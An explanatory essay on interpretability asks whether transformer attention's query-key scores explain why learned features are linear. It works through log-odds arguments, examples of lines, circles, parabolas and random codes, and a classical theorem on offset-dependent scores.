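# Do attention's query-key scores explain why transformer features are linear?

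## Why is the output layer not enough to explain linear features?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It represents each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text as a vector, a long list of numbers. It updates these vectors layer by layer, then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model learns the vectors in training without anyone designing them, and much of the research field called interpretability consists of working out what they contain.

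Researchers have repeatedly found that a weighted sum of the vectors' coordinates can often recover properties of a text that a person could name, such as its sentiment or the latitude of a city it mentions. They call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counts 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

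It is not obvious why transformer features should be linear, since a transformer has many nonlinear steps and could in principle store a property in a form that only another network could decode. The best-developed explanation, which is supported by theorems, starts from the output layer, where the model turns its last vector into next-token probabilities. A rival explanation is that attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, can only use features that are linear. This explanation is worth considering because the theorems about the output layer cover only a small part of the network.

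### The parts of a transformer

The residual stream is the vector that a transformer keeps for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the results of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

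The layers come in two types. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer applies a nonlinear function to each token's vector separately. An attention layer works across tokens, using several attention heads in parallel. Each head determines which tokens to take information from and what to copy from them.

For the choice of tokens, the head multiplies the vector $x_i$ of the token that looks by a fixed matrix $W_Q$, which yields a query. It multiplies the vector $x_j$ of each token it may look at by another fixed matrix $W_K$, which yields a key. The dot product of query and key is the query-key score:

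$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K\right) x_j$$

The query-key matrix, $W_Q^\top W_K$, gives the score directly from two residual-stream vectors, and the score is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. The matrix's rank cannot exceed the head dimension, which is the length of the queries and keys and is often 64 or 128. In a large model, any one head's scores therefore depend on only a low-dimensional part of the residual stream.

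Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The head averages the looked-at vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by two more fixed matrices (the value and output matrices), and adds the result to the looking token's residual stream.

The formula above does not include word order. Some models add it to the starting vectors. Others add it to the score itself, and *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) describes two common ways to do this. Rotary position embedding rotates the query by angles that grow with the distance between the two tokens before taking the dot product. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to that distance. A model using either method can distinguish near tokens from far ones without storing position in the residual stream,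 which matters for any argument about why stored positions have the shape they do.

The unembedding, which follows the last layer, is a fixed matrix with one vector $u_y$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final residual-stream vector with $u_y$ is the score for $y$ as the next token, and a softmax over the vocabulary turns these scores into probabilities.

### Three meanings of "linear"

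A feature is any property of the input that these vectors represent, such as a token's position, a noun's category, or the language of a sentence. Calling a feature "linear" can mean several things, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from switching between these meanings.

The weakest claim is that the feature is linearly decodable, meaning that some weighted sum of the coordinates returns it. Researchers test this by fitting a linear probe, a simple model that learns the weights from examples. We learn very little about shape from a successful probe. If a network stored the number $t$ at the point $(t, t^2)$, the values would trace a parabola, but a probe could still read $t$ from the first coordinate. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the survey by Lee and colleagues lists their work among its counterexamples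 to the hypothesis. A probe can still pick out Tuesday, because a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six.

In a straight-line encoding, the values of a quantity lie in order along one direction, like marks on a ruler. The most common alternative is a periodic encoding, in which the values run around one or more circles. If the values also move steadily along a line as they circle, they form a helix.

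Another idea is that features add, so the vector for a cheerful sentence in French contains a French vector plus a cheerful vector, plus vectors for whatever else is true of the sentence. In an essay in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledged that the team's earlier definition had conflated this with the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. He kept only the mathematical part, that features combine by addition and that scaling up a feature's vector makes the feature more intense. A circle representing the days of the week can satisfy this definition, because each point on the circle defines a ray, and moving out along Tuesday's ray means "more strongly Tuesday". A line through the origin that encodes position by distance fits less well, because doubling the vector for position 200 would give position 400 rather than a more intense position 200.

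These are differences of mathematical type as well as emphasis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) examines how each kind of object transforms under a change of coordinates $h \mapsto Ah$. A displacement $v$ between two vectors becomes $Av$, while a probe's weights $w$ become $A^{-\top}w$. Both are stored as lists of the same length, but we can't use one in place of the other without first choosing a way to measure angles and lengths. The direction that best reads a feature may therefore differ from the direction in which to push the vector to change that feature. The same change of coordinates sends lines to lines but can turn a circle into an ellipse, so a claim about "circles" in a residual stream should still hold when the coordinates are stretched.

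The choice of meaning for "linear" also affects how many features a model can store. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) establishes a gap in capacity between features that only add up as directions and features that a linear function must also be able to read back.

### Log-odds and the final vector

The output-layer argument begins with a short calculation. Write $h$ for the final residual-stream vector. The softmax gives the next token $y$ the probability

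$$P(y) = \frac{e^{h^\top u_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{h^\top u_{y'}}}$$

Now compare two candidates, "queen" and "king". They share a denominator, so it cancels from the ratio, and taking the logarithm leaves

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h^\top\left(u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}\right)$$

The left side is the log-odds of the two words. The right side is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $h$, with the difference of two unembedding vectors as weights. So for the model to make "queen" more likely than "king" in the right contexts, that preference must be linearly decodable from its last vector, however complex the computation in earlier layers.

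For a single pair of words, this is close to an identity. But gender shows up in many pairs (man and woman, *roi* and *reine*), and the formula gives each pair its own direction. For gender to have one direction, all these directions must be the same. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalize this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, and assume that the difference vectors of all the pairs point the same way in the unembedding. The log-odds within any pair then equal the dot product of $h$ with the common direction, times a positive number that depends on the pair, so one probe works for all the pairs.

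Park and colleagues tested whether a trained model meets the condition, using 27 concepts and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Most of the concepts were relations from a standard analogy test, such as country and capital or verb and past tense, and four were pairs of languages. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the remaining pairs and checked how well the left-out pair lined up with it, using 100,000 random word pairs for comparison. Every concept passed except the relation between a thing and its part. The directions also worked for steering. After the words "Long live the", adding enough of the male-to-female direction to the final vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

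That doesn't explain why the pairs should agree. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question with a simplified model of language in which a few hidden yes-or-no concepts underlie every text. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. Each full combination of concepts corresponds to exactly one next token.

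Their log-odds argument assumes that the trained model gives male versus female the same log-odds in every context that leaves gender open, whatever values the other concepts take. By the formula above, the king-queen difference and the man-woman difference then have the same dot product with every such context vector. The two differences must therefore be equal, and so parallel, within the space those context vectors span. Independent concepts satisfy the assumption, but concepts in real language are seldom independent, and Jiang and colleagues themselves call the requirement stringent.

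So they added an argument from gradient descent, which trains the network through many small corrections. When a context does fix gender, the token of the wrong gender has probability zero. Softmax can approach zero only as the gap between the two tokens' scores grows without limit, so training keeps lengthening the difference vectors. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on this kind of loss converges to the direction that separates the two sorts of context by the widest margin. That direction depends on the contexts and is the same for every word pair, so the difference vectors for all the pairs converge to it. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts, trained on the fuller task, the difference vectors for a concept in the unembedding had average cosine similarities between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 means exactly parallel.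 LLaMA-2 showed the predicted kind of alignment between contexts and words, but it was considerably weaker.

The output-layer account comes from these two papers. In this account, softmax makes log-odds linear in the last vector, and gradient descent aligns the directions for different word pairs. Jiang and colleagues concluded that linear structure is a by-product of learning conditional probabilities and is not specific to any architecture. If that held at every layer, we would not need attention to explain linear features.

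### Where the argument stops

As it stands, the output-layer argument does not explain linear features in intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues point out that both papers define the model as a softmax over dot products between a context vector and the unembedding, and only the final vector enters such a product. Park and colleagues had acknowledged this limit and left the activations of intermediate layers to future work. The miniature model of Jiang and colleagues is even more limited, because it takes each context's vector from a lookup table and so has no intermediate layers to describe.

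One might hope to carry the result backwards. Let $h^{(l)}$ be the vector after layer $l$, and let $\Delta_k$ be what each later layer $k$ adds. Because the residual stream is a sum, and leaving aside the rescaling that most models apply before the unembedding,

$$\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \left(h^{(l)} + \sum_{k>l}\Delta_k\right)^{\!\top}(u_a - u_b)$$

The part that comes directly from $h^{(l)}$ is linear, as before. But each $\Delta_k$ also depends nonlinearly on $h^{(l)}$, through MLP layers and attention weights. The next-token prediction loss is computed only from the final output, so a feature could be represented in the middle of the network in a form that no weighted sum can recover, provided that some later layer converts it before the end.

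Real models seem to use this freedom to some extent. A popular technique called the logit lens applies the unembedding to intermediate vectors as though they were the final layer's output. According to *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), it suffers from representational drift, meaning that intermediate vectors may be out of alignment with the unembedding. Later versions of the lens correct for this with a learned linear map and shift for each layer. Where this correction works well, the middle layers evidently hold next-token information in linearly decodable form, but that is an empirical finding, which the log-odds formula does not predict. Elhage and colleagues also found that in models with large residual streams, the unembedding mostly interacts with a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the others free to carry information between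 layers.

In experiments, linear structure often looks clearest in the middle layers, which the theorems don't cover. In the studies of sentiment and detoxification that Lee and colleagues reviewed, probing and steering worked best in middle layers and less well towards the end. A study of traits such as truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal got its best results at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. The nonlinear arrangements in the survey came most often from the last layer, where numbers in addition problems formed spirals. I would not give this last pattern much weight, because it comes from a handful of studies, and the researchers in each chose which features and layers to examine.

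None of this refutes the output-layer account. Sentiment may fade late in the network because the network has already used it and replaced it with more specific information about the next word. But the account does not explain the middle-layer results, and the survey lists the relation between depth and linearity as an open problem.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) extends the idea to the middle layers by noting that the value and output matrices, which carry what a head copies, act linearly on the residual stream, as the unembedding does. The paper proves that any feature decoded through such a linear map occupies the same subspace in every context. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the paper's definition of a decodable feature requires, among other things, that a linear function can recover it. The theorem also leaves open the feature's shape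 within the subspace, since a plane can contain a line, a circle or a scribble.

Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the linear unembedding with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden vectors reached only about 20%, and the number embeddings formed no circle. On other random seeds, circular structure did appear and the probe succeeded. So when the output layer doesn't require linearly readable features, the model may or may not learn them. The runs without circles probably don't count against attention as an explanation, even though the model still had its attention heads. A head in this task presumably only has to fetch two numbers that always appear in the same positions, so its scores can ignore which numbers they are. Saurez and colleagues also exclude query-key routing from their theory,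 because it is a nonlinear kind of gating that may not obey the same constraint.

### Forming a representation and using it

Lee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of claim, which we need to separate before asking whether attention fills the gap. A claim about formation concerns how a feature comes to be in the vectors, specifically whether, for a given model, layer, feature and set of texts, some weighted sum plus a constant predicts the feature to within a stated error. A claim about use concerns whether editing the vector to change the feature's value changes the model's output to match.

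A probe can show only that a feature has formed, because it can read information from a vector even if no later layer uses it. Even that result depends heavily on how the feature is described. In a network trained on records of Othello games, linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers instead probed for whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99% about halfway through the network. Someone who used only the black-and-white probes might have concluded that the representation was nonlinear.

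In the functional-use explanation, which joins the two kinds of claim, a feature forms in a certain arrangement because attention has to use it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* cites a 2022 argument by Elhage and colleagues that a neuron can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step, but not a nonlinearly represented one. The functional-use explanation applies the same intuition to attention heads.

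To support the query-key explanation, someone must find a line or a circle, show that a head's attention weights respond when the feature changes, and show that this use is the reason for the shape. The explanation also has a logical gap. With the looking token held fixed, a query-key score is a weighted sum of the looked-at token's coordinates, which requires only that the feature be linearly decodable, and the parabola from earlier meets that requirement. Explaining lines and circles takes a further premise, for instance that one fixed matrix has to make the same comparison from every position in a text.

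In its strong form, the explanation is that if a head's scores depend on a feature, the feature's values must lie along a line, around circles, or on a helix, which combines the two, because no other arrangement could produce the scores the task requires. A single mathematical counterexample would disprove this. It would consist of a set of vectors that follows none of these patterns and a query-key matrix that still produces the required scores. A trained model would also disprove it if editing a feature of some other shape shifted a head's attention in the way the feature's meaning predicts. Finding such a feature with a probe alone would not be enough, because perhaps no head uses it.

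According to the weak form, attention favours lines and circles. Other arrangements would work but be less efficient, perhaps because they take up more of a head's few dimensions, and training tends to end with the more efficient ones. A single counterexample can't refute this, and a single success is only weak evidence for it, because regularities in the training data might produce the same shapes without attention's influence. Testing it therefore requires a comparison. It would count against the weak form if lines and circles turned up just as often in features that no head uses, or if they persisted unchanged in models trained so that the output layer still needs the feature but attention does not.

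## What can a query-key score compute from a feature?

Because the score is linear in each of the two token vectors, it can be split up by feature. Suppose the looking token's vector is a sum of feature vectors, $x_i = \sum_m a_m f_m$, where $a_m$ is the strength of feature $m$ in that token. Suppose likewise that the looked-at token's vector is $x_j = \sum_n b_n f_n$. Writing $W_{QK}$ for the query-key matrix and multiplying out gives

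$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n a_m b_n\, G_{mn}, \qquad G_{mn} = f_m^\top W_{QK} f_n$$

The score is therefore a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. Each $G_{mn}$ is a number that the model learns in training and then applies to every text. It can be positive, negative or close to zero. (Models also divide the score by the square root of the head dimension, but this constant can be folded into the matrix.)

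*On attention heads and bilinear forms* shows that in models that add a position vector to each token's starting vector, the first layer's query-key score expands into four terms: content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. A head can use any of these without using the rest.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) applied the expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a residual-stream vector into features plus a small error. When the model judged whether a banana is yellow, some heads had scores that rose when a "yellow" feature on the query side met a "banana" feature on the key side, and fell when "red" met "banana". Other heads did the reverse. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads changed the model's answer from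 "Yes" to "No". So a head's score can depend on whether two different features go together, as well as on whether two tokens share a feature.

### Attention log-odds

A high score doesn't guarantee much attention, because softmax makes the tokens compete. What matters is how one token's score compares with another's. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. For two candidates $j$ and $k$, the softmax denominators cancel, as they did for "queen" and "king", leaving

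$$\log\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j - x_k)$$

For a fixed attending token, the log-odds between two attended tokens are linear in the difference of their vectors. The same argument applies at the output layer, where the final vector $h$ corresponds to the query and the unembedding vectors correspond to the attended tokens' vectors. However, the model computes the attended tokens' vectors anew for each text, while the unembedding vectors are fixed.

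Position encodings that act on the score change the formula slightly. ALiBi adds a constant that depends on the distance between $j$ and $k$. Rotary embedding in effect uses a different query-key matrix for each distance between query and key, so the log-odds are still linear in $x_j$ and in $x_k$ but no longer depend only on $x_j - x_k$.

The gradient-descent argument of Jiang and colleagues has a counterpart in attention. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) studies a simplified attention model and proves that gradient descent turns the attention weights towards the direction that separates the most useful tokens from the others by the widest margin. *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (2024) expresses this separation by requiring the chosen token's score to exceed every other token's by at least 1. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (2023) adds that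 if training favours a single token, the weights have to grow without limit, as the difference vectors do in the output-layer argument.

The parallel is only partial, though. Jiang and colleagues let the vectors themselves change during training, whereas the attention theorems concern how a head learns to read token vectors it is given. The theorems therefore don't explain why the vectors have any particular arrangement. To explain that, we need to look at what different arrangements allow a head to do.

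### Ranking values on a line

Suppose a token with value $t$ has the vector $(1, t)$, so that the vectors lie on a straight line. For any query-key matrix, the score of a key with value $s$ is $c_0 + c_1 s$, where $c_0$ and $c_1$ depend on the query token. If the matrix multiplies the two values, a query token with $t = 5$ gives keys with values 4, 5 and 6 the scores 20, 25 and 30. A different matrix could give the score $(t-5)s$, which increases with $s$ when the query token's value is 7 and decreases with $s$ when it is 3.

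If a feature's values lie along a straight line, no query-key matrix can score 5 above both 4 and 6, because 5 is their midpoint and its score is always the average of theirs. An attention head can give higher scores to larger values or to smaller ones, but it can't give the highest score to a value in the middle.

*QUEST* (2026) describes the same behaviour in terms of length, since a key's score depends on its length as well as its alignment with the query. If a feature's values lie along a line through the origin, a larger value gives a longer key, which raises the score for every query that points the same way.

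Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, prove the limit for token positions. A middle position can outscore the first only if $c_1$ is positive and the last only if $c_1$ is negative, so it can't outscore both. A head that reads position from a line therefore can't pick out the previous token, because the current token is usually also a candidate and holds the last position. If the model forbids tokens from attending to themselves, the previous token becomes the last position and the head can pick it out. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) use this trick in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformer mechanisms.

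Han and colleagues also trained small transformers to find the previous token, using sequences of up to 20 tokens, and tested them on sequences of 60. With ALiBi, whose penalty is also linear in position, a model with one layer and one head reached 18% accuracy. A model with two layers and four heads reached 100%, and they attribute this to information from the tokens' content. The limit applies to a single score and a single feature, and larger models can avoid it.

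Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) prove a more general version of this limit in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*. A key can never get the top score if it lies inside the convex hull of the other keys, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. They derive this from an earlier theorem about words that the output layer can never make the most likely next word.

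Their paper also identifies an exception. Most transformers apply layer normalisation before attention, which centres each vector's coordinates on zero and rescales the vector to a fixed length. All the keys then lie on a sphere, and no point on a sphere is inside the hull of the others. Brody and colleagues tested this in a four-layer language model with a residual stream of only eight coordinates. Rescaling reduced the share of keys that could never get the highest score from between 32% and 51% in each layer to zero. They expect the effect to matter less in large models, where few vectors fall inside the hull of the others even without rescaling.

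Normalisation can therefore bend a straight line into an arc, which allows a peak in the middle. Yang and colleagues describe a lookup method based on this, in which a query for 5 gives key 5 a score of 4, key 4 about 3.995 and key 6 about 3.998. The gap between the matching key and its neighbours shrinks quickly for larger values, and a query for 50 scores key 50 only about 0.0000003 higher than key 51. The method also needs the value to be normalised separately from everything else in the residual stream, which standard transformers don't do. I doubt that it makes lookup along a straight line work in practice, except for short ranges of values.

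### Peaking at a middle value with a parabola

A head can pick out a middle value easily if the looked-at token also stores the square of its value. Let the query be $(t, 1)$ and the key $(2s, -s^2)$. The score is

$$2ts - s^2 = t^2 - (s-t)^2$$

which is highest at $s = t$. For $t = 5$, keys 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24, and keys 3 and 7 score 21. The right key leads its neighbours by 1 whether the value is 5 or 5,000. If keys 0 to 10 are all present, key 5 gets about 56% of the attention, and multiplying the query-key matrix by five raises this to about 99%. To look two places back instead, the head can use the query $(t-2, 1)$, which is also a linear function of $(t, 1)$.

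The residual stream could store each value $t$ at $(1, t, t^2)$, which is neither a line, a circle nor a helix, and one query-key matrix of rank 2 would produce the required preferences from every position. This disproves the strong form of the functional-use explanation. If the query has value $t$ and the key has value $s$, softmax cancels the $t^2$ in the score because it is the same for every key, so the preferences depend only on the difference between the two values. An offset score can therefore force a line or a circle only under extra conditions, such as a limit on the length of the vectors, which this arrangement would violate as $s^2$ grows.

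The parabola also works in trained networks. *Parabolic Positional Encoding* (Øhrstrøm, Cabral Muchacho and colleagues, 2026) adds a parabola in the distance between image patches to the attention scores of vision transformers, and shows that the result is exactly a dot product between a query that uses only its own position and a key that uses only its own. A model trained on images 224 pixels wide classified 74.9% of images correctly at 1,024 pixels, compared with 42.3% for rotary embedding. The designers built the parabola in, so this is evidence that attention can use one, but not that training would discover one.

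### Shifting values around a circle

Now put twelve values on a circle, 30 degrees apart, like the hours on a clock. The value $t$ has the vector $(\cos 30t°, \sin 30t°)$. If the query-key matrix turns the looking token's vector back by two steps, the score is

$$\cos\big(30(t-2-s)°\big)$$

which peaks at $s = t-2$. From $t = 5$, key 3 scores 1, keys 2 and 4 score 0.87, keys 1 and 5 score 0.5, and key 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. The same matrix works from every starting value, and a different rotation gives a different offset. With these raw scores, attention is spread out and key 3 gets only 18%. Multiplying them by 20 raises its share to 88%.

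The circle wraps around, so from 1 the head attends back to 11. That suits months but not token positions, where 13 should differ from 1. Han and colleagues show that adding cosines with several unrelated speeds solves this, because the waves all peak together only at the chosen offset. They checked this numerically for offsets up to about 50,000.

But training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. A query-key matrix fitted to sine and cosine positions on sequences of 20 tokens selected the previous token for only 45% of the new positions at length 60, and for 34% at length 128.

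The circle also needs to exist only in the queries and keys, not in the residual stream as a whole. If the twelve months had mutually perpendicular vectors, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ could still map them to twelve points on a circle, and the head would work just as well. A plot of the full vectors would show no circle, although a linear probe trained to find the clock coordinates would recover one. This leaves a serious gap in any argument that infers what the residual stream looks like from what a head computes. However, perpendicular vectors use up a dimension for every value, so a model with many values to store would benefit from arranging them more compactly.

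### Matching items with no order

Many properties have no natural order. When a head attends to an earlier mention of the same name, the score only has to be high if the names match and low otherwise, so "Alice" doesn't have to lie between two other names.

Random codes can do this. Each item could get a vector of 64 coordinates, each randomly set to $+1/8$ or $-1/8$. The dot product of a code with itself is 1, and with another code it is usually within about 0.125 of zero. Among 1,000 items, the best wrong match typically scores only about 0.4. If all 1,000 items are in the text and the head multiplies the scores by 10, the matching item gets about 91% of the attention. If it multiplies them by 20, the matching item gets more than 99.9%. The codes don't form a line or circle, and exchanging the codes of two items would make no difference.

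Yang and colleagues compare several arrangements for looking up one of $N$ positions:

| Arrangement of the keys | Coordinates needed | Lead of the right key |
|---|---|---|
| A separate perpendicular direction for each value | $N$ | 1 |
| Nearly perpendicular random codes | Proportional to $\log N$ | About 1/2 or more, with enough coordinates |
| A line bent by layer normalisation | 4 | Shrinks as the values grow |
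| A parabola | 2 | 1 |

The parabola looks best here, but the comparison ignores the length of the vectors. Random codes all have the same length, while a parabola for values up to 1,000 has coordinates as large as a million. The parabola also requires items to have numeric values, which names don't have.

Random codes are less suitable when the head has to find an item other than the current one, such as the month two places back. Because these codes have no order, the query-key matrix has to store a separate pairing for every item. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) studies how many such pairings fit into queries and keys of a given size. When the item vectors overlap, the pairings interfere with one another, and in experiments performance changed sharply near the predicted capacity. Dividing the same total number of key coordinates among several heads increased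 the capacity. Items arranged in order on a circle don't need separate pairings, because one rotation maps every item to its match. This supports the weak form of the functional-use explanation, but only for heads that work with offsets.

### Comparing bits within a token and between tokens

Some conditions are beyond any single score. Suppose each looked-at token has two bits, $a$ and $b$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ and each stored along its own direction. We want a head to prefer tokens whose bits differ, which is the "exclusive or" of the two bits. With the query fixed, linearity in the key token's vector, which *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) also relies on in its proofs, means that the score must have the form $c + pa + qb$. The two tokens with differing bits have scores that add up to

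$$(c + p - q) + (c - p + q) = 2c$$

and the two tokens with equal bits also have scores that add up to $2c$. The first two can't both score higher than the last two, whatever the query is.

An earlier MLP layer can solve this by computing the product $ab$ and writing it to the residual stream as a new feature. The head can then rank keys by $ab$ as it would by any other feature. Yang and colleagues show that an MLP layer can compute any function of a set of bits, and their simplest construction needs four hidden units for two bits. The square in the parabola serves the same purpose, because no score can produce $s^2$ from a key that stores only $s$.

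A query-key score can easily compare a bit of the query token with a bit of the key token, because it multiplies the two vectors together. If both bits are $\pm 1$, their product is $+1$ when they are equal and $-1$ when they differ. Adding up these products compares many bits at once. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) uses such a head to predict patterns on a grid of cells. When the head compares $k$ features, a complete match scores $\beta k$ and any other key scores at most $\beta(k-1)$, where $\beta$ is a factor the head can increase. At $\beta = 5$, a complete match gets about 148 times the attention of a key with one mismatch.

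Trained heads learn to do this. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained a single head to find a matching token among 16 and output its label. Each of the 16 tokens had random $\pm 1$ bits and a label, and a looking token carried a copy of one token's bits in a different encoding. The head reached 99% accuracy. When the head dimension was large enough, each bit in the query interacted mainly with its counterpart in the key, so the table of $G_{mn}$ values was nearly diagonal. Swapping the relevant key coordinates of two tokens moved all the attention from one to the other.

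The method also worked with values drawn from a multidimensional Gaussian, which form a round cloud instead of a line or circle, although accuracy fell to about 85% when the head dimension was only 8. A head can therefore learn to match values that have no simple arrangement. The researchers chose the token vectors and trained only the head, so the experiment doesn't show which arrangement a whole model would learn.

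### The arrangement depends on the operation

Attention's requirements for a feature therefore depend on how the head uses it. A head that attends to another mention of May is doing lookup, which works with any sufficiently distinct codes. A head that attends to the month two before May is matching at an offset, which takes little capacity if the months form a circle and much more if their codes are unrelated. A head that attends more to later months is ranking them, so it needs one direction along which the months come in order. A full circle has no such direction, because the values rise on one side and fall on the other.

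To predict a feature's shape from its use in attention, we would need to know which of these operations the heads perform. Many heads read the same residual stream, so a single feature may have to support several operations. For example, heads could use a helix to match offsets around its circles and to rank values along its length, which might be a reason for a model to learn one.

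## When does a score force a line or a circle?

The parabola disproves the strong form of the functional-use explanation, but the possible curves are still restricted. A classical theorem lists every arrangement that lets a score depend only on the difference between two values. These include lines, circles, helices, parabolas and spirals. Limiting the length of the vectors leaves mainly circles.

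### The offset theorem

Suppose one head computes an offset score from an integer-valued feature, such as token position, so that $s_{ij} = f(i-j)$ for all integers $i$ and $j$. We can write the scores as a matrix with a row for each query and a column for each key. Moving one row down and one column right never changes the entry, so the score for query 7 and key 5 equals the score for query 8 and key 6. A matrix with this property is called a Toeplitz matrix. Its rank $r$ can't exceed the head dimension, because every entry is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector of that length.

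According to the theorem, in the $r$ dimensions that affect the score, a single fixed matrix $A$ turns every key into the next one.

To prove this, discard any part of the keys that is perpendicular to every query, since it changes no score. Then discard any part of the queries that is perpendicular to all the remaining keys. This leaves an $r$-dimensional space that the queries $q_i$ span and the keys $k_j$ also span. Choose $r$ positions whose queries form a basis, and stack those queries as the rows of a matrix $M$. Stack the queries of the positions one step later as the rows of a second matrix $M'$. Moving both tokens one step along leaves the score unchanged, so for every $j$

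$$M' k_{j+1} = M k_j$$

$M$ is invertible because its rows form a basis. $M'$ must be invertible too, because the vectors $M k_j$ span the whole space and $M'$ produces every one of them. Therefore

$$k_{j+1} = A k_j, \qquad A = M'^{-1} M$$

and $A$ does not depend on $j$. Applying it repeatedly gives $k_j = A^j k_0$ and

$$f(n) = q_0^\top A^{-n} k_0$$

For the scores to stay the same, the queries have to move in a way that compensates, with $q_{i+1} = A^{-\top} q_i$.

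The eigenvalues of $A$ determine which functions $f$ are possible. These are the numbers $\lambda$ for which $A$ multiplies some nonzero vector by $\lambda$. Each eigenvalue contributes a term $\lambda^{-n}$ to $f$, and complex eigenvalues come in pairs and contribute sinusoids. Because all the keys come from a single starting key, an eigenvalue that occurs twice also contributes a term with a factor of $n$, one that occurs three times adds a term with $n^2$, and so on. So $f$ is an exponential polynomial, which is a sum of exponentials, sinusoids, polynomials and products of these.

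This result is much older than transformers. *Characterization of Polynomials as solutions of certain functional equations* (2017) credits the version for continuous functions to Levi-Civita in 1913. *Montel-type theorems for exponential polynomials* (2014) gives a version that covers the integers, which says that a finite-dimensional space of functions consists of exponential polynomials if it contains every shifted copy of its members. Andersson and Carlsson (2015), in *On the Kronecker and Carathéodory-Fejer theorems in several variables*, describe the matrix version, Kronecker's theorem, in which the rank equals the number of terms, with each polynomial of degree $p$ counted as $p+1$ terms. Zhang (2026), in *PJ-RoPE*, applies the same reasoning to attention by treating a move to the next offset as an operator and classifying position encodings by that operator's roots.

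The theorem excludes some useful functions. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (Lian, 2026) proves that no score of this finite-dimensional kind can fall in proportion to the logarithm of distance. In the paper's exploratory comparisons, a learned penalty on log-distance gave language models lower loss than a more elaborate attention operator did. That operator had itself beaten ordinary softmax attention on texts twice the training length. A head can only approximate this penalty from stored positions, so the designer has to add it to the score directly.

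### The shapes on the list

| Eigenvalues of $A$ | Score at offset $n$ | Arrangement of the keys |
|---|---|---|
| A complex pair of size 1 | A sinusoid | A circle or ellipse |
| 1, twice | Linear in $n$ | Evenly spaced points on a line |
| 1, three times | Quadratic in $n$ | A parabola |
| A complex pair of size 1, and 1 twice | A sinusoid plus a linear term | A helix |
| A positive number other than 1 | Exponential growth or decay | Points on a ray, with spacing that changes by a constant factor |
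| A complex pair of another size | A growing or shrinking sinusoid | A spiral |
| A complex pair of size 1, twice | A sinusoid multiplied by $n$, plus a plain one | A winding curve whose radius grows steadily |

For the straight line, the key at position $j$ is $(1, j)$ and the query at position $i$ is $(i, -1)$, so the score is $i - j$. The constant coordinate is necessary. *Structured low rank decomposition of multivariate Hankel matrices* (2017) uses the linear function as an example of a rank-2 table that can't be split into two rank-1 tables of the same type.

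Lines and circles are less distinct than the table suggests. Andersson and Carlsson point out that a polynomial term appears when two exponentials with nearly equal rates partly cancel, as in

$$x = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{e^{\varepsilon x} - 1}{\varepsilon}$$

Almost any small disturbance separates the two rates again, so an exact line is a borderline case. A very slow circle is hard to distinguish from a line. If a circle takes 10,000 tokens to complete, the first 500 positions cover only 18 degrees, and the sine of the angle stays within 2% of a straight line. A researcher who finds an apparent line over a short range of positions may be looking at part of a circle.

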